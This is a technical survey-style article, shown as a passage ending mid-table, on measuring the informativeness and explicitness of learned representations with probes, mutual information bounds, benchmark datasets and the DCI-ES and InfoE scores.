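# Explicitness and informativeness of learned representations

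## Factors, codes and probes

Representation learning trains a function, called an encoder, to turn raw data, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, into a list of numbers that other programs can use more easily. This list is called a code. One way to find out what information a code contains is to encode an image whose contents are known, such as a red cube turned 20 degrees to the left, and try to recover the colour, shape and angle from the code alone. Researchers run this test on both image models and language models, but they disagree about what counts as passing and how much a pass shows.

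### The set-up

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, state the usual assumption that data arise in two steps. First, a few underlying quantities, called factors, take values, and then the observation is generated from those values. For the cube, the list of factors z contains shape, colour and angle. A generator g, which may be a graphics program or the physical world plus a camera, turns these into the image x = g(z). In this toy world, the three factors determine all 12,288 numbers in a 64 by 64 colour image.

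The encoder r receives only the image x and outputs the code c = r(x). Each entry of c is a code dimension. A code may have ten dimensions, as in the models of Locatello and colleagues, or hundreds. They trained their encoders without labels, as is common, so the encoders did not have to store colour in a single dimension, or at all. After training, colour might be encoded in the third dimension, spread over all ten, or absent from the code.

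Finally, the experimenter freezes the encoder, runs it on many images with known factor values, and trains a probe, a new predictor f, on the resulting pairs of code and factor value. The cube needs three probes, one each for shape, colour and angle, and each takes the entire code as its input. The prediction is ẑ = f(c) = f(r(g(z))), which ideally equals z. The simplest probe is linear, a weighted sum of the code dimensions plus a constant. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and small neural networks can fit more complicated relations.

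A flexible probe can memorise its training data, so it should be scored on images it wasn't trained on. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) splits a collection of about a million images into 295,000 for training the probes, 16,000 for choosing their settings and 726,000 for computing the reported scores.

Papers use different letters for the factors and the code, which can confuse readers who compare them. Eastwood and colleagues use z for the factors and c for the code, whereas *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020), a review of the available scores, uses v for the factors and z for the code.

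### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of held-out images for which the probe outputs the right value. It suits a factor with separate categories, such as shape. With four equally common shapes, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 30% is poor. Accuracy is misleading when one value is much more common than the others. If nine objects in ten are red, a probe that always outputs "red" reaches 90% without using the code.

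The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids that problem. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object is red, for which the probe outputs a number that should be higher when the answer is yes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a red object gets a higher number than a randomly chosen image without one. A probe that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Carbonneau and colleagues rescale the AUC so that chance is 0. A factor with many values needs one probe per value, each separating that value from the rest, and the score is the average of their AUCs. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses AUC, and reports that probes for laughter, emotion and accent, trained on a speech model's internal activations, all passed 0.99 by the model's eighth layer.

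For a continuous factor such as the angle, the usual starting point is the mean squared error: the gap between the predicted and the true value, squared and averaged over the images. R-squared puts this on a common scale by comparing it with how much the factor varies in the first place:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

If the angles are spread evenly between −30 and 30 degrees, their variance is 300. A probe that is typically about 5 degrees off, with a mean squared error of 25, then has an R² of about 0.92. A probe that outputs 0 degrees for every image has an R² of 0, and a less accurate probe has a negative R².

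Other scales set zero at a different baseline. Carbonneau and colleagues rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1 and report 1 − 6 × (mean squared error), which is 0 when the predictions are no better than random draws from that range. But if the factor is evenly spread, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of 1/12 and so scores 0.5, which would be respectable as an R².

Cross-entropy applies to probes that assign a probability to each category. The loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the true value, and lower is better. If the image shows a cube, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.11 when the probe assigns "cube" a probability of 0.9, 1.39 when it splits the probability evenly over four shapes, and 2.30 when it assigns "cube" a probability of 0.1. Two probes with the same accuracy can differ a good deal in cross-entropy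 because confident mistakes produce large losses. Eastwood and colleagues use cross-entropy for categorical factors and squared error for continuous ones.

Mutual information needs no probe. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Four equally likely shapes amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. A code dimension that separates cubes and cylinders from spheres and cones, and does nothing more, has 1 bit of mutual information with shape. To compute it, one sorts the values of a code dimension into bins and counts:

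I(z_j; c_i) = Σ_a Σ_b P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of images in which factor z_j has the value a and dimension c_i falls in bin b, while P(a) and P(b) are the shares of each alone. Locatello and colleagues estimate mutual information from 10,000 images, using 20 bins. As Carbonneau and colleagues warn, the estimate depends on the number of bins, and it becomes unreliable for several code dimensions at once because most combinations of bins then contain few images or none. It works best for comparing one factor with one dimension, so probes are used to assess the code as a whole.

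### Data with known factors

All these scores compare something with the factor's true value, which is usually unknown for ordinary photographs. A photograph of a parked car, for example, doesn't come with a record of the car's exact angle or the hue of its paint independent of the lighting. Factors are also correlated in natural data. In an example from Carbonneau and colleagues, the colour of a fruit depends on the kind of fruit, so a probe that seems to detect colour may be detecting the kind. Benchmark designers avoid both problems by choosing the factor values first and generating images from them, usually covering every possible combination.

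Four datasets recur in this literature. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart at different sizes, rotations and positions, and was made as a "unit test" of whether models recover known factors. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 colour images that differ in floor, wall and object colour and in scale, shape and orientation, so it is the closest of the four to the red cube example. Cars3D contains 17,568 renderings of 183 types of car from 24 directions and four elevations, based on the car models used in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). MPI3D, from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues, 2019), contains 1,036,800 photographs of a robotic arm carrying 3D-printed objects. Its seven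 factors are the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the angles of two joints.

3D Shapes has 480,000 images (10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15), one for each combination of values of its six factors, so knowing an object's shape does not help predict its colour.

Changing a factor must also change the image. A cube turned by 90 degrees looks the same as an unturned one, so no encoder can tell them apart from the image. The printed objects in MPI3D also have axes of symmetry, but these never line up with the arm's rotation axes, so both joint angles still affect the image.

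Gondal and colleagues made two simulated versions of their scenes to test how far results on such tidy data carry over to messier data. Encoders trained on simulated images did rather poorly on the real photographs. Choosing a method and its settings by their scores in simulation worked better, beating a random choice 72% of the time with realistic renderings and, surprisingly, 78% of the time with crude ones.

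### Sentences in place of images

For language, a grammar can do the job of a renderer. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences with a probability attached to each rule, and used it to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The encoder is an already trained language model, and the code is its activations at one layer.

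The grammar also lets the experimenters control which values occur together. For example, they could vary how often positive sentiment coincides with the science domain and measure the effect on the scores. They used one linear probe for each value of each label, and each probe detected its value with high accuracy but performed at chance on the other labels.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) traces linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017, and cites Conneau and colleagues, who probed sentence codes for syntactic properties in 2018. In a simple recent example from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy from a single vector. For one of the models, that vector is the last-layer activation at the sentence's full stop.

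Labels added to natural recordings are a weaker substitute for factors the experimenter set. In the speech experiment with an AUC above 0.99, all the Welsh recordings came from one speaker and all the New Zealand recordings from another, so the accent probes may have relied partly on the speakers' individual voices.

### The criteria of 2018

For some years researchers judged codes mainly by looking at images to see whether a model seemed to have separated the factors. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) set out to measure this separation numerically. They rendered 200,000 images of a teapot in varying colours and poses, trained four kinds of encoder on them, and fitted probes that show how much each code dimension contributes to predicting each factor. They based three criteria on these probes.

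Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, needed a way to evaluate their new training method and arrived at essentially the same three criteria as Eastwood and Williams. They note in a footnote that they did so in parallel and independently. Some of the vocabulary was older, since Ridgeway (2016) had already listed "compact" and "explicit" among the properties of a good representation in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*.

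| Property of the code | Eastwood and Williams | Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dimension carries information about at most one factor | Disentanglement | Modularity | Disentanglement (D) |
| One or a few dimensions carry each factor | Completeness | Compactness | Completeness (C) |
| The best available probe recovers the factors | Informativeness | No separate name | Informativeness (I) |
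| A simple probe recovers the factors | Informativeness, with a linear probe | Explicitness | Explicitness (E) |

The last two rows match least closely. Informativeness in the 2018 framework is the prediction error of whichever probe the experimenter picks, and Eastwood and Williams remarked that a linear probe can extract only what the code represents explicitly. Ridgeway and Mozer used a simple probe from the start, a logistic regression scored by AUC. Four years later, Eastwood and colleagues scored the amount of information and the ease of extracting it separately. Usage still varies. Carbonneau and colleagues use "explicitness" to mean complete recovery of the factors, whether or not the relation is linear. "Disentanglement" is more ambiguous because it names one criterion in the 2018 framework and the whole goal almost everywhere else, so "modularity" is the safer word for that criterion.

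The two groups differed in substance on compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer left it out of their definition of a disentangled code, and their main example was an angle covering the full circle. If the angle is stored as a single number, 359 degrees and 1 degree lie far apart, although the two views look almost the same. Storing the pair (sin θ, cos θ) instead keeps them close but requires a second dimension. Eastwood and Williams kept the criterion but conceded that common models cannot be expected to fit a circular factor into one dimension. Later writers have mostly sided against compactness. For instance, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) treat informativeness and modularity as arguably the most important properties in *Enriching Disentanglement*.

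### What a good code must do

The first view is that a good code is informative, meaning that some probe, however complex, can recover the factors from it. The second is that a good code must be explicit, meaning that a simple probe can recover them. Its supporters point out that raw pixels already contain every visible factor but are hard to use. The third is that the code must also be modular, so that changing a cube's color doesn't change the dimensions for its shape and angle.

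Critics of all three worry that a factor may be easy to read from a model yet have little effect on what the model does. The experimenter adds the probe, and the model's later stages may never use the information it picks up. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point about language models and describes a check by Elazar and colleagues. They used a linear probe to find the direction that carries a feature, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Mueller and colleagues also intervened on the activations. By the usual scores, most of the features they studied responded to a single concept, yet changing the feature that best tracked one concept often shifted several other concepts.

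## Informativeness: can the factors be recovered at all?

If an encoder turns the picture of the red cube into numbers from which no program can work out the cube's angle, nothing that relies on the code alone can use the angle. Most other faults in a code can be repaired. If colour and shape are mixed across ten dimensions, a later stage can learn to unmix them, and if the relation between code and angle is curved, a larger network can fit the curve. The best reason to ask about recovery first is that no later stage can restore lost information from the code alone.

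People who train an encoder also rarely know what others will use it for. Eastwood and Williams point out that this makes it hard to know in advance which factors matter, so the safest policy is to discard as little as possible. They also describe a case in which informativeness is the only one of their three criteria that still works. If the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, the original axes can't be identified from the data, and an encoder can recover the factors only up to an arbitrary rotation. That rotation affects the encoder's modularity and compactness scores but not its informativeness.

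High modularity also doesn't guarantee that a representation is useful. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image is perfectly modular, since no dimension responds to more than one factor, but its output contains no information about the factors.

### Three definitions

Eastwood and Williams defined informativeness as a probe's prediction error, so lower was better. Eastwood and colleagues turned the scale round:

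I_j = 1 − E[ ℓ(z_j, f_j(c)) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, such as squared error, f_j is the probe for factor z_j, and E is the average over held-out images. A perfect score is 1, and the score for the whole code is the mean of the factors' scores. The score measures informativeness only if the probe is flexible enough to extract everything the code contains about the factor.

The choice of probe can reverse the ranking of two encoders, as it did in the teapot experiment of 2018. One encoder came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into a slightly noisy code and learns to rebuild them. Another came from InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that a second network can recover some of the generator's inputs from its images. With linear probes, InfoGAN had the lower error, 0.23 against the VAE's 0.37. With random forests, the VAE had the lower error, 0.09 against InfoGAN's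 0.13. Much of the information that the linear probes missed in the VAE's code was present in a form they could not read, so someone who saw only the linear results would have wrongly concluded that the VAE had lost more about the teapots.

Mutual information removes the probe from the definition altogether:

I(z_j; c) = H(z_j) − H(z_j | c)

The entropy H(z_j) is the uncertainty about the factor, in bits, before seeing the code. The conditional entropy H(z_j | c) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who uses the whole code as well as possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes mutual information as the theoretical limit on how much one can extract. For a categorical factor, a fully informative code leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information equals H(z_j). For a continuous factor, the mutual information can be infinite, so counting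 bits works best with categories or bins.

The third definition is exact and involves no probabilities. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, require that some function h return every factor from its code:

h(r(g(z))) = z for every combination of factor values z

Category theory, the branch of mathematics they use, calls a map that another map can undo in this way a "split monomorphism". For ordinary functions, this means that no two combinations of factor values share a code. Two colours and two shapes give four combinations, and any four different vectors meet this condition, however they are arranged. If the red cube and the red sphere have the same vector, the code fails because h can return only one answer for it. Zhang and Sugiyama considered a stricter rule, that the encoder itself be the inverse of the generator, but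 rejected it because the code would then need the same form as the factors, which are often unknown during training. They also assume that different factor values give different images, which excludes cases like the cube turned by 90 degrees.

Under the exact definition, an encoder either passes or fails, and the result ignores how far apart the codes are. An encoder that multiplies a factor by 0.01 passes, although a little noise or rounding could make neighbouring values indistinguishable. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and Sugiyama therefore propose a score that needs no probe and penalises an encoder for bringing different factor values closer together. In their tests, a code that only shrank the factors got a perfect 1.00 on the probe-based scores, but 0.18 on the distance-based score that uses the worst pair and 0.49 on the one that uses the average. The low scores seem harsh, given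 that multiplying by 100 would repair the code, but they do reflect a sensitivity to noise that the exact definition does not measure.

For factors with finitely many values, the three definitions agree on when informativeness is perfect. An ideal probe makes no errors if and only if no uncertainty about the factors remains, which is equivalent to a suitable h existing. The definitions differ in how they measure partial loss of information.

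The terminology is less settled than the mathematics. Zhang and Sugiyama call the exact property "explicitness" in the first paper and "informativeness" in the second. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, use "informativeness" for the information a code dimension, or a group of them, carries about the input x, whether or not it concerns any factor. If an encoder devoted a dimension to the sensor noise in photographs of a robotic arm, that dimension would be informative in their sense, but a probe could not use it to predict anything about the arm. They chose this definition because the known factors in real data cover only part of what varies. Their closest equivalent to recovering a factor is a condition they call "interpretability", which requires the mutual information between part of the code and the factor to equal the factor's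 entropy. Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, instead defines informativeness as the normalised error of a low-capacity probe, which is closer to what most authors call explicitness.

### What a probe can prove

Nobody can compute H(z_j | c) directly for a code of any size, because that would require the true probability of each factor value given each possible code. A probe supplies an estimate of those probabilities, and its cross-entropy splits into two parts:

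cross-entropy = H(z_j | c) + D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss the probe incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never below the true remaining uncertainty. Subtracting both sides from H(z_j) gives a lower bound:

I(z_j; c) ≥ H(z_j) − cross-entropy

A factor with eight equally likely values holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits on new images, the code contains at least 2.5 bits about the factor. The other half bit may be uncertainty that the code leaves about the factor, or the probe may be assigning poor probabilities. If a second probe reaches 0.2 bits, the bound rises to 2.8 bits, and at least 0.3 bits of the first probe's loss came from the probe rather than the code. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 1.4 bits on the same code gives a valid but weaker bound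 of 1.6 bits. A probe that always gives each value a probability of 1/8 has a cross-entropy of 3 bits, so its bound is zero.

A good score shows that information is present, but the information may still be present when the score is bad. The bound applies only to cross-entropy measured on held-out data.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses the same decomposition to estimate how much uncertainty about the objects in an input remains once the representation is known.

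### Why the best probe is the right one

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers who want to measure mutual information should use the best-performing probe they can find, because every probe gives a lower bound and the best-performing one gives the highest. Many researchers who study language models prefer simple probes, because they fear that a powerful one will learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. Pimentel and colleagues regard the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy, since a probe that predicts well on new data must be drawing on information in the representation.

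They applied this to the multilingual version of BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context, and estimated how much information those vectors contain about parts of speech in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks, or probes, of varying depth and width, kept the one with the best validation score, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech, roughly 94% of the total. The share was 97% for Czech and 76% for Marathi. But the Czech probes had 1.17 million training words and the Marathi probes fewer than 3,000, so the difference may reflect the probes' training more than the vectors.

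*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also ranks probes by their held-out cross-entropy, although it mainly studies which dimensions carry the information. It acknowledges that this rule selects probes for the tightness of their estimates rather than for what they reveal about the structure of the code.

For a single code, the argument of Pimentel and colleagues is hard to fault. Comparing codes is riskier, because the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the true values. One example is their own comparison of BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Under their assumptions, a word can be recovered from its BERT vector, so BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque, BERT's probe had a cross-entropy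 of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.29 for fastText's, which would be impossible with perfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data.

The opposite error is to infer new information from a better probe score. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) constructs a case in which a logistic probe improves by about 0.026 nats (0.037 bits) when it receives a second input computed entirely from the first. The second input adds no information and helps only because the probe can't do the computation itself. A richer probe would reduce this kind of error, but a better score would still be evidence about prediction and wouldn't by itself prove that there is extra information.

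*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* adds that the 2020 argument is useful in practice only if the probe matches the true distribution, which finite data cannot guarantee. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also objects that mutual information is hard to estimate and assumes predictors of unlimited complexity. It instead uses "usable" information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract.

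### Raw pixels already pass

Even a perfect estimate would face a more basic objection. The data-processing inequality, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, states for deterministic encoders, says that processing an input can't add information about anything else:

I(z; r(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

If the encoder is invertible, the inequality also applies to the step from the code back to the image. Information can't grow in that direction either, so the two sides must be equal. Every invertible encoder therefore keeps all the information in the image, even one that only shuffles the pixels in a fixed order. By this standard, a learned representation can at best match the raw pixels. In measurements, a neural-network probe on raw pixels scores close to perfect.

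*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) used networks that are invertible by design, so their information about the input is the same for every setting of their parameters. It trained one such encoder against a linear classifier, to make the classifier fail. Linear classification was significantly worse from the resulting code than from raw pixels, even though the code retained all the information in the pixels.

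Pimentel and colleagues, who argued for using the strongest possible probe, recognized the same problem in their own proposal. If BERT never gives two words in context the same vector, one can in principle reconstruct a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of BERT. They ended by urging researchers to work out how to measure "ease of extraction" instead.

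In 2020, the uniqueness of the vectors was a mild but unproven assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text. For any two different prompts, the parameter settings that give both the same final vector form a set of measure zero, so a random starting point has zero probability of falling in it. Training by gradient descent doesn't move the model into that set either. The vector at the last position therefore determines the whole prompt with probability one. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, and coarse enough rounding could give different prompts the same vector.

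Information that can be recovered in principle may still be hard to recover. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees a single correct answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult. *Before the Choice* (2026) starts from the premise that a deterministic model's activations contain no information absent from the complete input, and therefore argues for studying how the model organises and uses that input.

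Given this objection, informativeness is not a complete account of what makes a code good, and it cannot rank codes that keep all the information. The original concern about lost information still applies, and many encoders do lose some.

### Detecting loss

Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of different sizes on the robotic-arm photographs, which have seven factors. The informativeness score was 0.75 with five dimensions, 0.92 with seven, 0.99 with ten and 1.0 with a hundred. The explicitness scores for the three smallest codes were 0.74, 0.71 and 0.72, so on explicitness alone the five-dimensional code would look slightly better than the other two, even though it recovers the factors worst. Their explicitness score measures a code's results with simple probes relative to that code's own best result, so a code with a mediocre best can still score well if simple probes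 come close to it.

A low informativeness score could still be caused by the probe rather than the code. Eastwood and colleagues therefore included a code made by adding random noise to the true factor values, which loses information that no probe can recover. With neural-network probes, this code scored 0.97 for both modularity and compactness and 0.99 for explicitness. Only its informativeness score, 0.89, reflected the loss.

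Some scores stay the same even when a representation loses entire factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial codes that kept some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the rest. The mean correlation coefficient, a popular score that pairs each code dimension with one factor and averages the correlations, stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because it counts only the matched pairs. The R² of probes trained to predict all ten factors fell roughly in line with the share of factors kept, to about 0.1 when only one remained.

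## Explicitness: can the factors be recovered easily?

An encoder cannot add to the image's information about the red cube, but it can change the form of that information. People who judge codes by explicitness see this change as the main reason to train an encoder. A program that works out the cube's angle from 12,288 pixel values may have to solve much of the vision problem itself. But if the angle is a weighted sum of ten code dimensions, a user only has to fit ten weights and a constant.

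Ridgeway and Mozer use small two-dimensional codes like the following to distinguish how much information a code contains from the form that information takes. Each dimension is 0 or 1. In code A, the first dimension is 0 for a cube and 1 for a sphere. In code B, the two dimensions are equal for a cube and different for a sphere. Both codes contain the full 1 bit of information about shape. A threshold on the first dimension recovers shape from code A. A linear probe fails on code B because no straight line separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), although a small neural network can succeed. On Ridgeway and Mozer's account, shape is more explicit in code A because recovering it takes less computation.

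### What a single neuron could read

Neuroscientists ask the same question about the brain. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) describe each glimpse of a face as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for each cell that carries signals out of the retina. As the face turns, moves or changes size, the point travels over a curved surface. Two people's faces give two surfaces that wind around each other without crossing, like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The retina's signals therefore contain the information about whose face it is, but no flat boundary separates the two surfaces. DiCarlo and Cox call such a representation "tangled" and argue that the visual system's main task in recognising objects is to untangle it.

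They care about flat boundaries because a neuron can do in one step roughly what a linear classifier does, which is to compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. The neuron adds up its inputs through stronger and weaker synapses and fires when the total is high enough.

Their main evidence comes from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys. Linear classifiers could accurately identify an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons there within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing, even when the object's position and size varied. More powerful classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large population of simulated neurons modelled on V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Because the classifiers and the number of neurons were the same, the difference must lie in the representation.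 The comparison would have been stronger with real V1 neurons.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, therefore define information as explicit if downstream neurons could read it out directly. They concede that a linear decoder may miss information in a more complicated format. But success with a simple decoder is also more revealing, because fewer formats would have allowed it. They also allow for nonlinear readout, since a neuron could plausibly compute a radial basis function, which responds most strongly to patterns close to a preferred one. *Decoding the Brain* quotes a similar definition from Misaki and colleagues, in terms of "biologically plausible readout in a single step", and points out that inferring the brain's own code from linear decoding assumes that the brain reads its signals in a sufficiently similar way.

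The choice of test images matters as much as the choice of decoder. A linear decoder can easily tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog using signals from the retina, because any two different images produce different patterns. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that using more photographs doesn't solve this problem if the same ones appear in training and testing, since a decoder with one weight per measured response can overfit to them. To show that cats and dogs are linearly separable, the experimenter has to test the decoder on new cats and dogs. Even then, accuracy that is well above chance but imperfect is hard to interpret in a brain, because the errors may come from noisy measurements. In an artificial network, the experimenter can read every activation directly, which mostly rules out that explanation.

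*Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* measured the amount of information and its readability separately. It first estimated how much information each neuron carried about an object's identity across different views, then tested whether a linear decoder could use a neuron's responses to distinguish two objects, each shown in 23 views. The paper points out that two neurons can carry similar amounts of information about identity and still differ in how well a linear decoder reads it. Linear separability increased from V1 to a later area called LL.

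A representation can make one factor easy to read without losing the others. In the textbook picture, an ideal object neuron responds to an object's identity regardless of its position and pose. A population of such neurons would collapse each face's surface to a single point, which makes identity easy to read but loses the pose. DiCarlo and Cox prefer a representation that flattens the surfaces and lines them up, so that one weighted sum gives the identity and another gives the pose. Their simulation of 500 neurons with only limited tolerance to changes in pose had this property. Ideally, the toy code for the cube would have it too, so that colour, shape and angle could each be read from the same numbers with a simple readout.

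### One classifier for each value

Ridgeway and Mozer turned linear separability into a score for factors with separate values. They train one logistic regression for each value of each factor, always on the entire code, so the score does not penalise a code for spreading a factor over many dimensions. The score is the average AUC:

explicitness = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_k AUC_jk

Here AUC_jk is the result for value k of factor z_j, and N is the total number of values over all factors. An uninformative code scores 0.5. They also tried radial basis function networks as probes but found logistic regression more robust. They preferred their scores to those of Eastwood and Williams partly because those scores require the experimenter to choose a penalty for the linear probe and a tree depth for the random forest.

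The average gives more weight to factors with more values. One of their datasets, small NORB, has photographs of 50 toys, and they reduced the camera's elevation and direction to two values each. Toy type therefore accounts for 50 of the 54 AUCs. A code that identified every toy perfectly but lost both camera factors would still score (50 + 4 × 0.5)/54, or about 0.96.

The score can also be low for a code that looks ideal. Suppose an object has four equally common sizes and one code dimension stores them as 1, 2, 3 and 4. A weighted sum can put size 1 or size 4 at one end of the scale, so their AUCs are 1. Sizes 2 and 3 have neighbours on both sides, so a linear probe can at best rank each above two of the three other sizes, which gives an AUC of 2/3. The average is about 0.83. If the code instead puts the four sizes at the corners of a square, a straight line can cut off any corner, and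 the score is 1. Ridgeway and Mozer discuss a pair of codes much like these and note that a Gaussian classifier, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each value, could recover size from both. A linear regression that predicts size as a quantity could also recover it from the single dimension.

In one experiment, they applied the score to the β-VAE, using pictures of video-game characters. A β-VAE is a VAE with an adjustable weight, β, on the part of its training objective that restricts the code. As β increased, modularity improved but explicitness fell, a trade-off that they say nobody had reported before. The fall in explicitness could mean that the codes had lost information about the characters, or that they had kept it in a form that logistic regression could not extract, and an average AUC from one kind of probe isn't enough to determine which.

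### The loss-capacity curve

Eastwood and colleagues, who introduced the DCI-ES scores, addressed this by training probes of increasing capacity on the same frozen code and plotting the lowest loss against capacity. Their main idea is that the capacity a user needs to exploit a code is part of the code's quality. For neural networks, capacity can be the number of parameters beyond those of a linear probe, and for random forests it can be the depth of the trees. If the loss is already at its lowest at low capacity, a simple probe extracts everything that the larger ones can. If the loss falls only at high capacity, the information is present but hard to extract.

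The curve ℓ(κ) gives the lowest loss among probes with capacity up to κ. In theory it never rises, because a larger network can compute whatever a smaller one can, but training sometimes fails to find the better solution. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) gives an example with "bag-of-words" vectors, which record only the words a caption contains. On the paper's score for spatial relations, logistic regression reached 0.359 from these vectors, while a neural network with two hidden layers reached 0.218. A curve through these two results would show performance falling as capacity grows, unless the logistic regression result also counted at the higher capacity.

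The next step is to measure the area between the curve and the code's own lowest loss, ℓ_min. For a series of capacities κ_0, κ_1, ..., κ_T, each pair of neighbouring points contributes a trapezium:

A = Σ_t (κ_t − κ_{t−1}) × ½ [ (ℓ(κ_{t−1}) − ℓ_min) + (ℓ(κ_t) − ℓ_min) ]

A small area means that low-capacity probes come close to the best result for this code. To make the area comparable between factors, Eastwood and colleagues divide it by the area of a triangle:

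Z = ½ (κ_T − κ_0) (ℓ_base − ℓ_ideal)

The baseline loss ℓ_base is what a predictor gets without using the code, for example by always predicting the factor's average. The ideal loss ℓ_ideal is usually 0. The triangle is the area under a straight line that falls from the baseline loss at the lowest capacity to the ideal loss at the highest. The explicitness of the factor is then

E = 1 − A / Z

and the score for the whole code is the average over factors.

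Suppose four probes have capacities 0, 1, 2 and 3 and losses 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, where the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. The code's best loss is 0.1, so the heights above it are 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. The three trapeziums have areas of 0.3, 0.05 and 0, totalling 0.35, and the triangle has an area of ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5. E is therefore 1 − 0.35/1.5, or about 0.77, and the informativeness score I is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Most of the lost explicitness comes from the first step, where the loss drops from 0.6 for the linear probe to 0.2 for the smallest nonlinear one.

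E is 1 when the lowest-capacity probe already achieves the code's best loss, and 0 when the loss falls along the straight line. E can also be negative. If the four losses were 1, 1, 1 and 0, the area would be 2.5 and E would be about −0.67, a reasonable score for a factor that only the largest probe can recover at all.

A code that is the same for every image is useless, but it gets a perfect explicitness score. Each probe has the baseline loss of 1, so the curve is flat, the area is zero, and E is 1. This happens because the area is measured above the code's own best loss, so that E ignores how much information there is and measures only how much harder it is to get with simple probes. E therefore means little without I, which is 0 for the constant code.

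### A score based on linear probes alone

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) calls earlier explicitness measures "rather ad hoc" and proposes one called InfoE. It is based on usable information, here called predictive 𝒱-information, where 𝒱 is the chosen family of predictors. For one factor, the formula is

InfoE = [ H_𝒱(z_j | nothing) − H_𝒱(z_j | c) ] / H_𝒱(z_j | nothing)

H_𝒱(z_j | c) is the lowest loss that any predictor in the family can achieve given the code, and H_𝒱(z_j | nothing) is the lowest loss when the input is an uninformative constant. The paper uses linear predictors, so InfoE is the share of the baseline loss that a linear probe removes. For a continuous factor, InfoE equals R². The constant code now scores 0.

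The table compares this with the DCI-ES scores on invented codes, using the same four capacities and treating the capacity-0 probe as the linear one.

| Code | Losses at capacities 0, 1, 2, 3 | I | E | InfoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.4 |
| Some information lost, the rest easy to read | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
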